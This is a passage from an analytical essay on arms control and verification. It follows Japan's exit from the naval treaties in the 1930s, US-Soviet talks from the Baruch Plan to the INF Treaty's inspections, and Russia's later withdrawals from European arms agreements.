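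Japan's navy had meanwhile been stronger relative to the American navy than the treaty ratio of 5:3 implied, because Congress had refused for years to fund the American fleet up to its treaty limits. In March 1934 Congress authorised enough ships to reach those limits, and the Japanese navy faced the prospect of an actual 5:3 ratio.

Japan responded by proposing a common upper limit, a single ceiling on total tonnage for every navy. Japan presented this as equality of right, since each country could choose to build up to the ceiling or stay below it. The British and Americans had to defend more than one ocean, and thought equal totals would leave Japan stronger than either of them in the western Pacific.

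In the preliminary talks in London in 1934, the United States held to the ratios. On 27 December, just after the talks ended, the American ambassador in Tokyo sent Washington his assessment (Grew, 1934, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*). Two days later, Japan gave formal notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty. The treaty required two years' notice, so the limits still applied until the end of 1936.

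A full conference opened in London in December 1935. The State Department's *List of Papers*, which summarises American telegrams day by day, shows how it broke down. Japan wanted to discuss other matters before parity, but the British would not agree. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told the Japanese that Britain was ready to decide on the common upper limit, and the French and Italians were prepared to join in rejecting it. In Tokyo, the foreign ministry wanted to avoid blame for a rupture and argued with the navy over whether to leave at once. Grew thought they disagreed about tactics, not aims. The Japanese delegation withdrew on 15 January 1936.

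American officials immediately disagreed about why Japan had left. Senator Key Pittman reportedly said that it wanted to start a naval race and that further efforts at limitation were futile. Norman Davis, who led the American delegation, disputed this, and the head of the State Department's Far Eastern division then disputed Davis's account. In February, the American embassy in Rome heard indirectly from the Japanese ambassador there that Japan's ranking admiral had assured a council in Tokyo that Japan did not intend to compete with the British or American navies. If he meant it, Japan wanted the common upper limit more for status than for ships. But the message was second-hand, and the Japanese government had an obvious interest in spreading it.

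### Information without limits

On 25 March 1936, the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that kept limits on the size and guns of each ship (qualitative limits) but dropped limits on each navy's total tonnage (quantitative limits). Capital ships could still not exceed 35,000 tons. Members had to tell one another their building programmes early each year and give a ship's main particulars at least four months before laying its keel. According to the State Department's list, President Roosevelt had suggested an informal agreement to report every decision to lay down a vessel of more than 100 tons.

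The treaty contained no ratio, which seemed to remove Japan's complaint. But the British and American governments also exchanged notes affirming that their own fleets would remain equal, a parity they both denied Japan. Roosevelt thought they need not publish the notes.

The new treaty limited capital-ship guns to 14 inches, provided that Japan and Italy agreed. The State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)* reported that in December 1936 British and Japanese officials discussed a possible "semi-official" Japanese assurance about the limit, with advance notice of any change. Britain then planned to tell Japan that it must decide whether to be the only power opposing the limit, according to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. Japan did not agree, and the limit rose to 16 inches.

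Britain also tried sharing information first. In the spring of 1937, its naval attaché in Tokyo gave the Japanese navy minister a copy of the British naval estimates and asked whether Japan would do the same. The Japanese promised to consider it but had not replied by June, according to *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*.

In December 1936, naval attachés in Tokyo thought that Japan might build one or more battleships of up to 50,000 tons, according to a telegram in the State Department's files. The telegram also records the navy minister's argument that publishing plans for future years would damage Japan's security and drag it into a competition it could not easily afford.

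On 5 February 1938, Britain, France and the United States sent Japan similar notes. According to ibiblio's chronology *Events Leading Up to World War II*, they cited "persistent and cumulative reports" that Japan was building or planned to build ships beyond the treaty limits, and said they would have to believe the reports unless Japan gave explicit assurances. A member of Parliament asked Eden about ships of 43,000 tons (Hansard, 1938), while Time magazine gave the figure as 46,000. Japan had not signed the 1936 treaty, so the three governments had no commitment to verify and were asking only for transparency.

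Japan refused to give the assurance on 12 February, eight days before the deadline. In its reply, quoted by ibiblio, it said that other countries had not accepted its reasonable wishes on disarmament, so it was not party to any fair treaty. It argued that "in the absence of quantitative limitation," merely sharing information about ships would not contribute to any "fair and equitable measure of disarmament." Japan remained willing to talk if quantitative limits came first, according to the Waikato Times' *Naval Building* (1938). In remarks reported in Papers Past's *Strong Cruisers*, a Japanese Admiralty official called an assurance a step back towards "the yoke of the ratio system."

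This argument was serious, though also convenient. Rules that apply equally to every ship can still favor the larger navy. Suppose one navy may have fifteen battleships and another can afford nine. If no ship may exceed 35,000 tons, the smaller navy cannot make up for having fewer ships by building bigger ones. If it must also announce each ship before starting work, the larger navy has time to match it. Japanese planners hoped that secrecy and size would alter the balance set by the ratio. They wanted ships so large that any American equivalent would be too wide for the Panama Canal.

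Japan also had a battleship program to hide. It had laid down *Yamato* at Kure in November 1937, three months before the notes, and it laid down her sister ship *Musashi* at Nagasaki in March 1938. Each displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns, the largest ever mounted on a battleship. Designers had begun work on the ships in the autumn of 1934, before Japan gave notice. The shipyards hid the hulls behind screens, and the navy called the guns 16-inch weapons.

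The *Yamato* did not violate the treaty limits, which had expired ten months before Japan laid its keel. But it does show that the Admiralty's confidence was less reliable once a government tried hard to conceal its shipbuilding. Foreign observers correctly suspected that Japan was building outsized ships, but the estimates circulating in February 1938 were at least 14,000 tons too low.

### A private enquiry and an open race

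The refusal may have been less final than it looked. According to Papers Past's *Arms Limitation*, the Japanese foreign ministry hinted a few days later that it might supply the information if asked unofficially, but Washington ignored the hint. Papers Past's *Details Refused* reported that naval circles in Tokyo had called the public request an affront and said it had hardened officers who had been inclined to allay foreign fears.

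The Japanese ambassador in London called at the Foreign Office and asked what assurances would be enough. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* set out the British terms on 1 March. Japan would have to declare that it had not built, was not building and did not presently intend to build any ship outside the treaty limits. It would also have to give maximum tonnages and gun sizes, and warn the other powers before departing from them. The ambassador asked whether Japan would receive similar information, and whether anyone would have to publish it. The British did not object to reciprocity and said they need only tell Parliament that the assurances were satisfactory.

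These terms dealt with the complaint about prestige, because Japan would not have had to accept a ratio or make a public concession. But the *Yamato* was already under construction, so no Japanese official who knew about it could honestly have given the first assurance. The ambassador may not have known. The British were not hopeful, and nothing came of his enquiry.

The three Western governments had to decide what to infer from Japan's silence. The 1936 treaty had an escalator clause, which allowed members to exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty did so. American officials disagreed about whether they could use it. According to *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)*, Davis thought they could not certify that Japan had authorised or built ships over the limits, and preferred to use an article about changed circumstances affecting national security.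 Hull (1938), the secretary of state, agreed in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship, but wrote that Japan's refusal to provide information was itself affecting American security.

Within days, Hull proposed a text stating that Japan's refusal left the treaty powers "no alternative" but to accept the reports (*The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*). The Americans were treating the lack of information as grounds for acting as if Japan had exceeded the limits. Their suspicion was correct, though they couldn't have shown it at the time, unlike the suspicion American officials based on a similar inference about Iraq more than sixty years later.

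France drew a different conclusion from the same evidence. It had not been able to establish that Japan was building such ships, and it feared what would follow in Europe if the limit were abandoned. According to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, when Britain and the United States invoked the clause on 1 April, France said it would stay within 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that limit. In the same report, Japanese naval circles said Japan would have to build bigger ships if the others did, without mentioning that it had already started.

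Britain spent another six weeks seeking some sign that Japan would respect the limit. It then ordered two larger battleships with 16-inch guns, as Papers Past's *Britain's Reply* reported on 31 May. On 30 June, the three powers signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons. According to Hansard, a junior minister told Parliament in July that new talks would achieve nothing while Japan refused to give any information or assurances.

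The refusal was not the only cause of this race. Roosevelt had asked Congress for a larger navy on 28 January, a week before the notes. Hull also repeatedly told the British that the United States did not want any new upper limit, although it accepted one in June. Even a full and truthful Japanese answer would have led to escalation, because it would have confirmed the worst reports. Such an answer could have prevented the larger Western ships only if Japan had been building smaller ones.

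### Whether a better ratio would have lasted

One explanation for Japan's withdrawal from the naval treaties is the ratio. Japanese officers objected to 60 per cent in 1921, ten years before the army seized Manchuria, and the quarrel of 1930 also preceded the seizure. Japan left the limits on capital ships by giving the required notice and waiting for the treaty to expire, not by cheating, which suggests that it objected to the terms rather than to restraint itself. In 1938 it refused to provide information for the same reasons it had given for leaving the conference two years earlier.

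The other explanation is that Japan's expansion in China would have ended any ratio. Japan occupied Manchuria from 1931 and was at war with China from July 1937. Three weeks before the notes, it announced that it would no longer deal with the Chinese Nationalist government. A newspaper editorial in the Papers Past archive argued that Japan wanted mastery in the Far East and would need to block off the China Sea. A government with that aim needed a fleet able to keep the Americans and British away, and they would not have accepted a ratio that allowed one.

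Japan's treatment of the bases supports this view. By leaving the Washington treaty, Japan also released the United States from its promise not to fortify Guam and the Philippines. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Britain proposed renewing the article containing this promise as a separate agreement. Roosevelt considered neutralising the Pacific islands, a plan that Hornbeck sent to Grew in 1937. If Japan had been concerned only with defending its home waters, it would have had strong reasons to keep the article, whatever it thought of the 5:5:3 ratio, but it risked losing the article to escape the ratio.

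The ratio probably explains why the treaties lost support in Japan when they did, and why the Japanese government saw a request for information as a demand to accept inferiority again. But 70 per cent, or even equality, might not have saved the treaties. After 1931, Japan had more use for a stronger fleet, and the British and Americans had more reason to fear one.

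## The United States and the Soviet Union, 1946–1987

Japan's relative strength and its aims changed before it left the naval treaties, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Comparisons over time are easier for the United States and the Soviet Union, because the same two rivals took up the problem repeatedly. They failed to agree on control of atomic energy in 1946 and on mutual aerial photography in 1955. In 1972 they limited their missiles without inspectors, and in 1987 they banned a class of missiles and admitted inspectors to verify the ban.

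### 1946: control first or prohibition first

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A committee led by Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal wrote a plan for the country to give them up. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from mining uranium to making bomb material. Because no government could lawfully run a plant that made bomb material, an inspector who found one doing so could report a violation without having to work out what the plant was for.

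The consultants set little of the timetable in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The Authority had to gain control of raw materials first, but governments would decide by negotiation when the United States would give up its plants, its bombs and its laboratory at Los Alamos. The consultants expected the American monopoly to disappear within five to twenty years anyway. They added that if the plan broke down halfway, the existing plants would still be on American soil, leaving the country "in a favorable position."

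Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. According to the text in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once a control system was operating effectively. Baruch opposed the veto because he thought a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, leaving too little time for a long debate about what to do.

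Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to a press report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* adds that Gromyko wanted to consider measures to ensure compliance only after the ban took effect.

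Both governments proposed a ban and some form of control, but they disagreed about which should come first, and either order would have left one of them exposed. The American plan, which put control first, would have required the Soviet Union to let foreigners survey its uranium and to give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. If Washington had then declared the control system inadequate and stopped, the Soviet Union would have lost its secrecy and several years of work. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone had the right to look for a Soviet programme. American officials were also relying on those bombs to offset Soviet troops in Europe while their own army demobilised.

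More inspectors could have confirmed that each side had completed a stage, but not that it would go on to the next. This is a commitment problem, in which a party cannot make a promise believable because it will later gain from breaking it. Negotiators can sometimes get around such a problem by dividing an exchange into small matching steps. That was difficult here because a government that gave up a bomb could build another, but some of the steps, such as revealing where its uranium was, could not be reversed.

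A better sequence might not have produced an agreement. In July, Gromyko said that inspection of the kind proposed was incompatible with national sovereignty. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, a scientific adviser warned in October that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. On 9 November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies working within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The two sides had moved closer on whether to have inspectors, but they still disagreed about when the inspectors would start and who could overrule them.

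In August 1945, Stalin had also ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his bombs either. In a private conversation in October 1946, a Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies without outside control. So the quarrel over sequence explains why neither government could safely accept the other's plan, but both might have refused even a safer one. In December, the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped it from going further, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

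### 1955: equal flights over unequal secrets

At the Geneva summit in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the two countries exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air. The proposal, known as Open Skies, was meant to show each side that the other was not preparing a surprise attack. The Soviet government rejected it as a cover for spying.

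Both countries would have had the same rights, but the Soviet Union had much more to lose by granting them. Anyone could buy maps of the United States and read about its bases in the newspapers. Suppose, for illustration, that each country had 50 bomber bases, and that the Soviet Union knew where 40 of the American bases were while the United States knew where only 10 of the Soviet ones were. If the flights raised both figures to 45, the Soviet Union would learn of 5 more bases and the United States of 35 more. Before the flights, an American surprise attack on every known base would have left 40 Soviet bases standing, and a Soviet attack would have left 10 American ones. After the flights, either attack would leave 5.

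American officials understood this reasonably well. Coe and Vaynman cite a 1951 Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimate that the United States would gain more than the Soviet Union from what inspectors happened to see, because Soviet society was closed. The same estimate expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research, where it knew less. A 1963 paper for the American arms control agency found that the main Soviet worry about inspection was military, since access to Soviet territory could give the Americans more targets and improve their ability to destroy Soviet forces in a first strike.

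Secrecy also hurt the Soviet Union. Because Americans could not see how few long-range bombers and missiles it had, they overestimated both in the late 1950s, and the supposed "gaps" helped to justify a large American build-up. Open Skies might have prevented some of the overestimation and the build-up that followed. But it would also have confirmed how far behind the Soviet Union was, and a government that doubts it could survive a first strike may prefer that its enemy overestimate its strength.

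The Soviet Union was willing to accept some inspections. In 1959 it accepted on-site inspections under the Antarctic Treaty, where they threatened no military secrets. In the same year it told the United Nations that inspections were necessary, but that before disarmament was complete they could reveal information harmful to a country's security. It proposed increasing inspection as disarmament advanced. In the 1960s it asked to inspect declared missiles and the factories that made them. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe on its own territory, because it was confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and wanted the moral high ground. The long record of American proposals and Soviet refusals therefore makes the United States look more willing to open its own sites than it was.

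The United States photographed Soviet territory without permission. Its U-2 spy planes flew over the Soviet Union from July 1956 until the Soviets shot one down in May 1960, and three months later an American satellite returned its first photographs.

### 1972: limits on what satellites could count

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both countries' long-range missiles, medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at their current levels, with inspectors to check compliance. The Soviet Union refused the inspectors and objected that a freeze would leave it behind. American officials concluded that they did not want Soviet inspectors in certain American weapons plants, but that they could not tell whether the Soviet Union was complying without inspecting similar plants there.

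Eight years later the two governments signed a similar agreement that required no inspectors. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, later called SALT I, produced a treaty on missile defences and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to American satellites, which could reliably detect launchers, meaning silos and missile submarines, but not the missiles themselves. The negotiators therefore limited launchers, whereas the freeze would have limited missiles.

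Both agreements relied on national technical means. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to deliberately conceal its forces in ways that would impede verification. The Soviet Union was now protecting overflights similar to those it had rejected in 1955. It could hardly have stopped the satellites, and it had its own. The photographs had also become less dangerous. In 1955 a list of Soviet bases could have provided the targets for a disarming attack, but by 1972 the Soviet Union had well over a thousand long-range missiles, many in hardened silos and others on submarines that satellites could not follow under water.

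The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers than the United States. It barred both sides from starting new silos for intercontinental missiles, which left the United States with 1,054 such launchers and the Soviet Union with about 1,618. The text stated neither figure, and the Soviet one was an American count. For submarine-launched missiles, the baseline was 656 American launchers and 740 Soviet ones. Each side could exceed its baseline by retiring older launchers, to a maximum of 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. In total, the Soviet Union could have roughly 2,358 launchers and the United States 1,710.

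American officials defended these figures by pointing to what the agreement left out. The United States had about three times as many long-range bombers, and it was fitting its missiles with several warheads each, which gave it a large lead in warheads. It had no plans to build more launchers in the next few years, whereas the Soviet Union was adding them quickly, so a freeze would stop only the Soviet buildup. The Soviet government pointed instead to American aircraft that could reach its territory from Europe or from carriers, and to British and French missile submarines. Soviet submarines also had to travel further to reach their patrol areas, so the Soviet Union needed more of them to keep the same number on station.

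Each side could therefore tell itself that the unequal numbers offset an advantage the other held. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had written in 1969 that an agreement might preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best," according to *The Purposes of Arms Control*. This reasoning was harder to apply to missile defence sites. The Pentagon wanted four American sites for every Soviet one, and American negotiators later reduced this demand to two for one. The Soviet Union insisted on equality and obtained it. Each side was allowed two sites, later reduced to one.

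The American justification did not last long. Satellite photographs showed missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carried, and the Interim Agreement did not limit warheads. During the 1970s the Soviet Union put multiple warheads on its own missiles, many of which were larger than the American ones. The Senate had demanded that any future treaty give the United States equal numbers, and in 1974 both governments accepted a common ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. They limited only what each side could check, and the arms race continued in warheads, which were harder to count.

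The two governments had not settled their wider rivalry when they signed SALT I. Less than three weeks before the summit, Nixon had ordered the mining of North Vietnam's ports, through which Soviet supplies arrived, and Brezhnev received him anyway. Soviet leaders continued to describe peaceful coexistence as a form of struggle between two social systems. In Europe, however, both sides were becoming more willing to accept the existing borders. West Germany had done so in a 1970 treaty with Moscow, and the four occupying powers had reached an agreement on Berlin in 1971. SALT I thus shows that ideological rivals can agree on arms control, but it does not refute Lodgaard's narrower claim that they can do so only if neither side intends to change borders by force.

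### 1987: inspectors at the factory gate

The Soviet SS-20 and the American Pershing II were intermediate-range missiles on mobile launchers. The SS-20 could hit targets throughout Europe, and the Pershing II could reach the Soviet Union in a few minutes, leaving little time to tell a real attack from a false alarm. Satellites could not track such missiles reliably because crews could move them at night and hide them easily. During the first round of talks, which broke down in 1983, the United States called for inspections "anytime, anywhere," but the Soviet Union refused.

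After talks resumed in 1985, the Soviet position changed. In August 1986 the Politburo discussed allowing inspections under an agreement on conventional forces in Europe. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were, "all that shame." The politicians outvoted him and sent him to negotiate the inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, the politicians had concluded that the military mostly wanted to hide waste and incompetence, and that revealing these would hardly alter the balance of power. In April 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev proposed very intrusive verification to the American secretary of state, George Shultz.

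The prospect of Soviet agreement made Americans look at their proposal more critically. Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth aircraft, radar and manufacturing methods. Officials nicknamed the idea "Fruit Loops," because the Soviets could have demanded to inspect a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended doing without on-site inspections. The chief Soviet negotiator, Yuli Vorontsov, could now complain that the Americans wanted to send inspectors only to the gates of a missile plant, while his government offered to let them inside.

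On 8 December 1987, Gorbachev and President Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all of both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, nuclear or not. By 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 and the Soviet Union 1,846. Inspectors first checked the numbers each side had declared, then watched the missiles being destroyed and confirmed that the bases had closed. Each side could also make 185 short-notice visits over thirteen years: 20 a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five.

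The treaty limited what inspectors could see. They could visit only sites that the other side had listed in its data exchange, so they had no right to search a forest or an unlisted factory. They had to give at least 16 hours' notice before entering the country but could wait until they arrived to name the site, and their hosts then had nine hours to get them there. A team of up to ten could normally stay for 24 hours. It could look only into spaces large enough to hold a banned item. The short-notice inspections excluded missile factories, for which the treaty had separate rules.

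The factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, posed the hardest verification problem. It had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile. The first stages of the two missiles looked the same, and both left the factory in closed canisters. Opening every canister would have revealed a great deal about the SS-25, so the treaty instead let up to 30 Americans live outside the factory and monitor its exits. They could measure and weigh large loads and open up to eight canisters a year. An X-ray scanner measured the second stage, whose dimensions distinguished the two missiles, without showing the rest. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a former Pershing rocket-motor plant in Utah. The Soviets later accused the Americans of recording scanner images a few centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

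The SS-25 was mobile, like the SS-20, and the Soviet Union might have hidden an SS-20 at an SS-25 base. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of the shelters at an SS-25 base and display the missiles and launchers for satellites to photograph. This required Soviet cooperation but revealed less than a visit by inspectors would have.

American officials knew that these arrangements could not rule out a hidden stock of missiles. But the treaty also banned flight tests, so a country with a secret stock would have had less reason over time to trust that its missiles would work. The treaty banned the missiles in Asia too, where the Soviet Union had at first wanted to keep some SS-20s, so inspectors did not have to tell a permitted SS-20 from an extra one.

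### Parity, monitoring or Gorbachev

People usually explain the change from refusal to agreement by parity (a rough balance between the arsenals), by better unilateral monitoring, or by the change in Soviet aims under Gorbachev.

| | 1946 | 1955 | 1972 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough strategic parity | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the United States could monitor alone | Very little | Little | Silos and submarines | Silos and submarines, but not mobile missiles reliably |
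| Gorbachev in power | No | No | No | Yes |
| Result | No agreement | No agreement | Limits without inspectors | Ban with inspectors |

The failures of 1946 and 1955 fit all three explanations, because none of the favourable conditions was present. They do show how a large imbalance affects transparency, since the side that was behind would have had to reveal where its few weapons and resources were, or promise not to acquire more, while the other kept its lead.

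SALT I was signed in 1972, thirteen years before Gorbachev took power, so an agreement did not require a change in Soviet aims. It does not show whether parity or monitoring mattered more, because the Soviet Union had moved closer to parity and monitoring had also improved. The failed freeze of 1964 is some evidence for parity, because the United States already had photographic satellites but also had several times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union. Coe and Vaynman would answer that the satellites were not yet good enough, and that the freeze covered missiles and production, which satellites could not see. Their explanation better explains why the 1972 agreement limited launchers, while parity better explains why the Soviet Union was willing to stop building them.

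The INF Treaty suggests that unilateral monitoring is not a full explanation, because the mobile missiles it covered were harder to watch than the silos of 1972. Parity does not explain the treaty's timing either, since the two strategic arsenals were roughly balanced both in 1983, when the talks failed, and in 1987. But the balance in intermediate-range missiles had changed. The United States began deploying new missiles in Europe in late 1983, so by 1987 the Soviet Union could remove a real threat by giving up its own missiles, though it had to destroy more than twice as many as the United States.

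The remaining explanations are Gorbachev and the safer inspections, which appeared at about the same time. Coe and Vaynman treat the Soviet change mainly as a new judgment of how much inspections would endanger the country. But the scanner at Votkinsk cannot have been the only cause. The Politburo overruled Akhromeyev on troop inspections, where the scanner was irrelevant, and Soviet negotiators later offered more access to missile factories than the Americans wanted. Earlier Soviet leaders could also have discovered that their generals were hiding incompetence, but Gorbachev had more reason to act on that discovery because he wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West.

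Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that some of the Soviet offers may have been bluffs. The United States did not test them by accepting, which would have put its own secrets at risk under the same rules. Gorbachev's new aims made Soviet inspections politically possible, but the American government still needed narrower inspections before it could accept the treaty.

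## Russia and the treaties it stopped observing, 1990–2026

A few years after the INF Treaty, foreign inspectors were visiting tank parks across Europe as well as missile bases. Between 1990 and 2010, Moscow and the West agreed to limit or disclose tanks, military exercises and nuclear warheads, and to allow observation flights. Most of the verification worked, but by February 2026 Russia, the United States or both had left or stopped carrying out most of these agreements.

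### Equal ceilings for two blocs

NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had negotiated over troop cuts in central Europe for nearly sixteen years without result. They disagreed about how many soldiers the East had, and the Soviet Union had little reason to give up its larger numbers. Gorbachev then accepted much deeper cuts for his side than for NATO. On 19 November 1990, 22 states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which covered the area from the Atlantic to the Urals. Each bloc could have 20,000 tanks, 30,000 other armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. No country could hold more than about a third of the two blocs' combined total.

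Every year, each member reported its equipment by unit and location. Other members could check the reports at short notice, and a country with more military sites had to accept more inspections. Inspectors could also ask to search undeclared areas, although the host could refuse. By late 1995 the members had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons.

Before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. It then claimed that several army divisions belonged to the navy and did not count. In response, Western governments delayed ratification. In 1991 Moscow agreed to count the divisions and to destroy or convert some of the weapons it had moved.

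In *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, Lippert (2025) compared 29 European agreements on conventional weapons since 1918 and found that only seven changed the existing balance. He called acceptance of the status quo "almost a necessary condition" of such agreements, because negotiators can rarely win changes that would otherwise take force. By status quo he mainly meant the military balance or the battle lines rather than the whole international order. He also tested the prediction that the stronger side would give up part of its lead when it was short of resources, saw its surroundings as benign and thought the balance unstable. His predictions failed in six of the 29 cases. The Soviet Union of 1990 seems to fit them, since it was the stronger side on land, was running out of money and had a leader who did not expect NATO to attack.

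### From parity to four to one

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991 and the Soviet Union in December. The CFE treaty's ceilings still applied to two groups of states, although the eastern group was no longer an alliance. That group's limit of 20,000 tanks had been divided into 13,150 for the Soviet Union and 6,850 for its allies. When the Soviet successor states divided the Soviet share, Russia received 6,400. By 2004 all the former allies had joined NATO, whose members could then together hold up to 26,850 tanks on paper. Without requiring any breach of the treaty, these changes had shifted the ratio of permitted tanks from 1:1 between the blocs to more than 4:1 between NATO and Russia.

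These figures exaggerate the danger to Russia. NATO countries had far fewer tanks than the treaty allowed and were cutting further, and the new members had joined by choice, many because they feared Russia. But accurate inspections could not resolve Russia's complaint, which was about what the treaty permitted.

In 1999, at a summit in Istanbul, the CFE members signed an adapted treaty that replaced the bloc ceilings with national ones and limited the foreign forces in each country. Russia ratified it in 2004. The NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised at the same summit. Russia denied that these promises were a condition of ratification. It also objected that the Baltic states, which joined NATO in 2004, had never joined the CFE treaty, so no ceiling applied to forces there. The two sides now disputed the rules as well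 as their shares, because they disagreed about which promises were part of the agreement.

Russia suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe on 12 December 2007 and stopped sending data and admitting inspectors. NATO members kept sending Russia their data for almost four years, then stopped. Russia formally withdrew on 7 November 2023, and the NATO members suspended the treaty the same day.

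Inspectors could still count tanks when Russia suspended the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) treaty in December 2007, so verification had not failed technically. It is less clear that Russia's main objection was to an outdated balance. The treaty also limited how many weapons Russia could keep in its north-west and near the Caucasus, where it had fought in Chechnya. In August 2008, eight months after the suspension, Russia went to war with Georgia. Like Japan in the 1930s, Russia had both a grievance about the ratio and a growing use for force, and each was a reason to leave.

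### Ukraine's request in February 2022

The Vienna Document is a set of confidence-building measures that the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including Russia and Ukraine, have accepted as a political commitment. They must give 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 9,000 troops and invite observers to those involving at least 13,000. Exercises called without warning to the troops taking part are exempt from the advance notice, and Russia held many large ones from 2013 onwards. A state can also ask another to explain unusual military activity. The other state must answer within 48 hours, and the first can then call a meeting.

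In early 2022, Russia sent troops to Belarus for what it called an exercise. Its defence ministry said troop numbers would stay below the level that required advance notice, while NATO expected about 30,000 Russian troops. On 11 February, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain its forces near the border and in occupied Crimea. Two days later, the Ukrainian foreign minister said that Russia had not answered, and he called for a meeting.

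Russia did not attend the talks that followed. Its officials said publicly that the troops were on Russian soil and threatened nobody, and on 15 February they announced that some were returning to base. On 18 February, six days before the invasion began, the American ambassador told the OSCE that Russia had probably massed between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and around Ukraine.

The request added little to what was known about the size of the force, because governments and satellite companies had already described it in detail. But it gave Russia an easy way to offer an innocent explanation, if it had one, by naming the units and saying when they would go home. Russia's silence was therefore some evidence of its intentions, but not strong evidence, because Russia had also failed to attend a meeting that Ukraine called about a build-up in April 2021, and no invasion followed that spring.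 Even a full answer might only have told Ukraine which units were about to attack, which was Lodgaard's worry about such measures.

In December 2021, Russia published two draft treaties that would have ended NATO's enlargement and removed forces NATO had stationed in the countries that joined after May 1997. In its reply, the United States tried to separate a factual question from the wider dispute. It offered to let Russia check that missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland held no Tomahawk cruise missiles, in exchange for similar checks at two Russian bases. This would have addressed a long-standing Russian suspicion. Russia answered that the United States had ignored its main demands. Lippert suggests that differing views of the status quo partly explain why the West largely rejected the Russian proposals. Those differing views may also explain why the offer of inspections made so little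 difference to Russia.

### Withdrawals and violations

In the Russian account, the United States began the collapse. It gave notice in December 2001 that it would leave the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and left the following June. The nuclear policy scholar Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that Russia was complying with the treaty at the time. American officials wanted defences against a few missiles from countries such as Iran or North Korea. Russian planners worried that defences too limited to stop a full Russian attack might still stop the Russian missiles that survived an American first strike.

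Perkovich contrasts a Russian tendency to cheat on agreements with an American tendency to withdraw from them. The ABM Treaty allowed withdrawal on six months' notice, so the United States broke no rule by leaving and Russia had time to respond, but the treaty's limit on missile defenses still ended. He adds that many governments now question whether the United States can be trusted in negotiations.

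The United States replies that Russia broke other treaties first. Its case is strongest for the INF Treaty. In 2014 it accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile beyond 500 kilometres, the shortest range the treaty banned. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the Americans relied on their own monitoring. According to American intelligence, Russia tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for weapons meant for ships or aircraft, and then at a shorter range from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

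Russia said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed a launcher and a missile container to foreign officers, but the Americans stayed away because looking at the container would not show the missile's range. Russia in turn claimed that the American launchers in Romania could fire Tomahawks. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. American monitoring had convinced the US government and its NATO allies, but the United States had no procedure for settling the dispute with Russia.

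A party may also cheat because the terms no longer suit it. Perkovich argues that if the balance shifts and nobody adjusts the agreement, the disadvantaged side will become interested in cheating or leaving, and that Russia may have seen the INF Treaty this way. He still regards secret violation as illegitimate. A government with this complaint could have asked for new terms or given notice that it was leaving, as Japan did in 1934.

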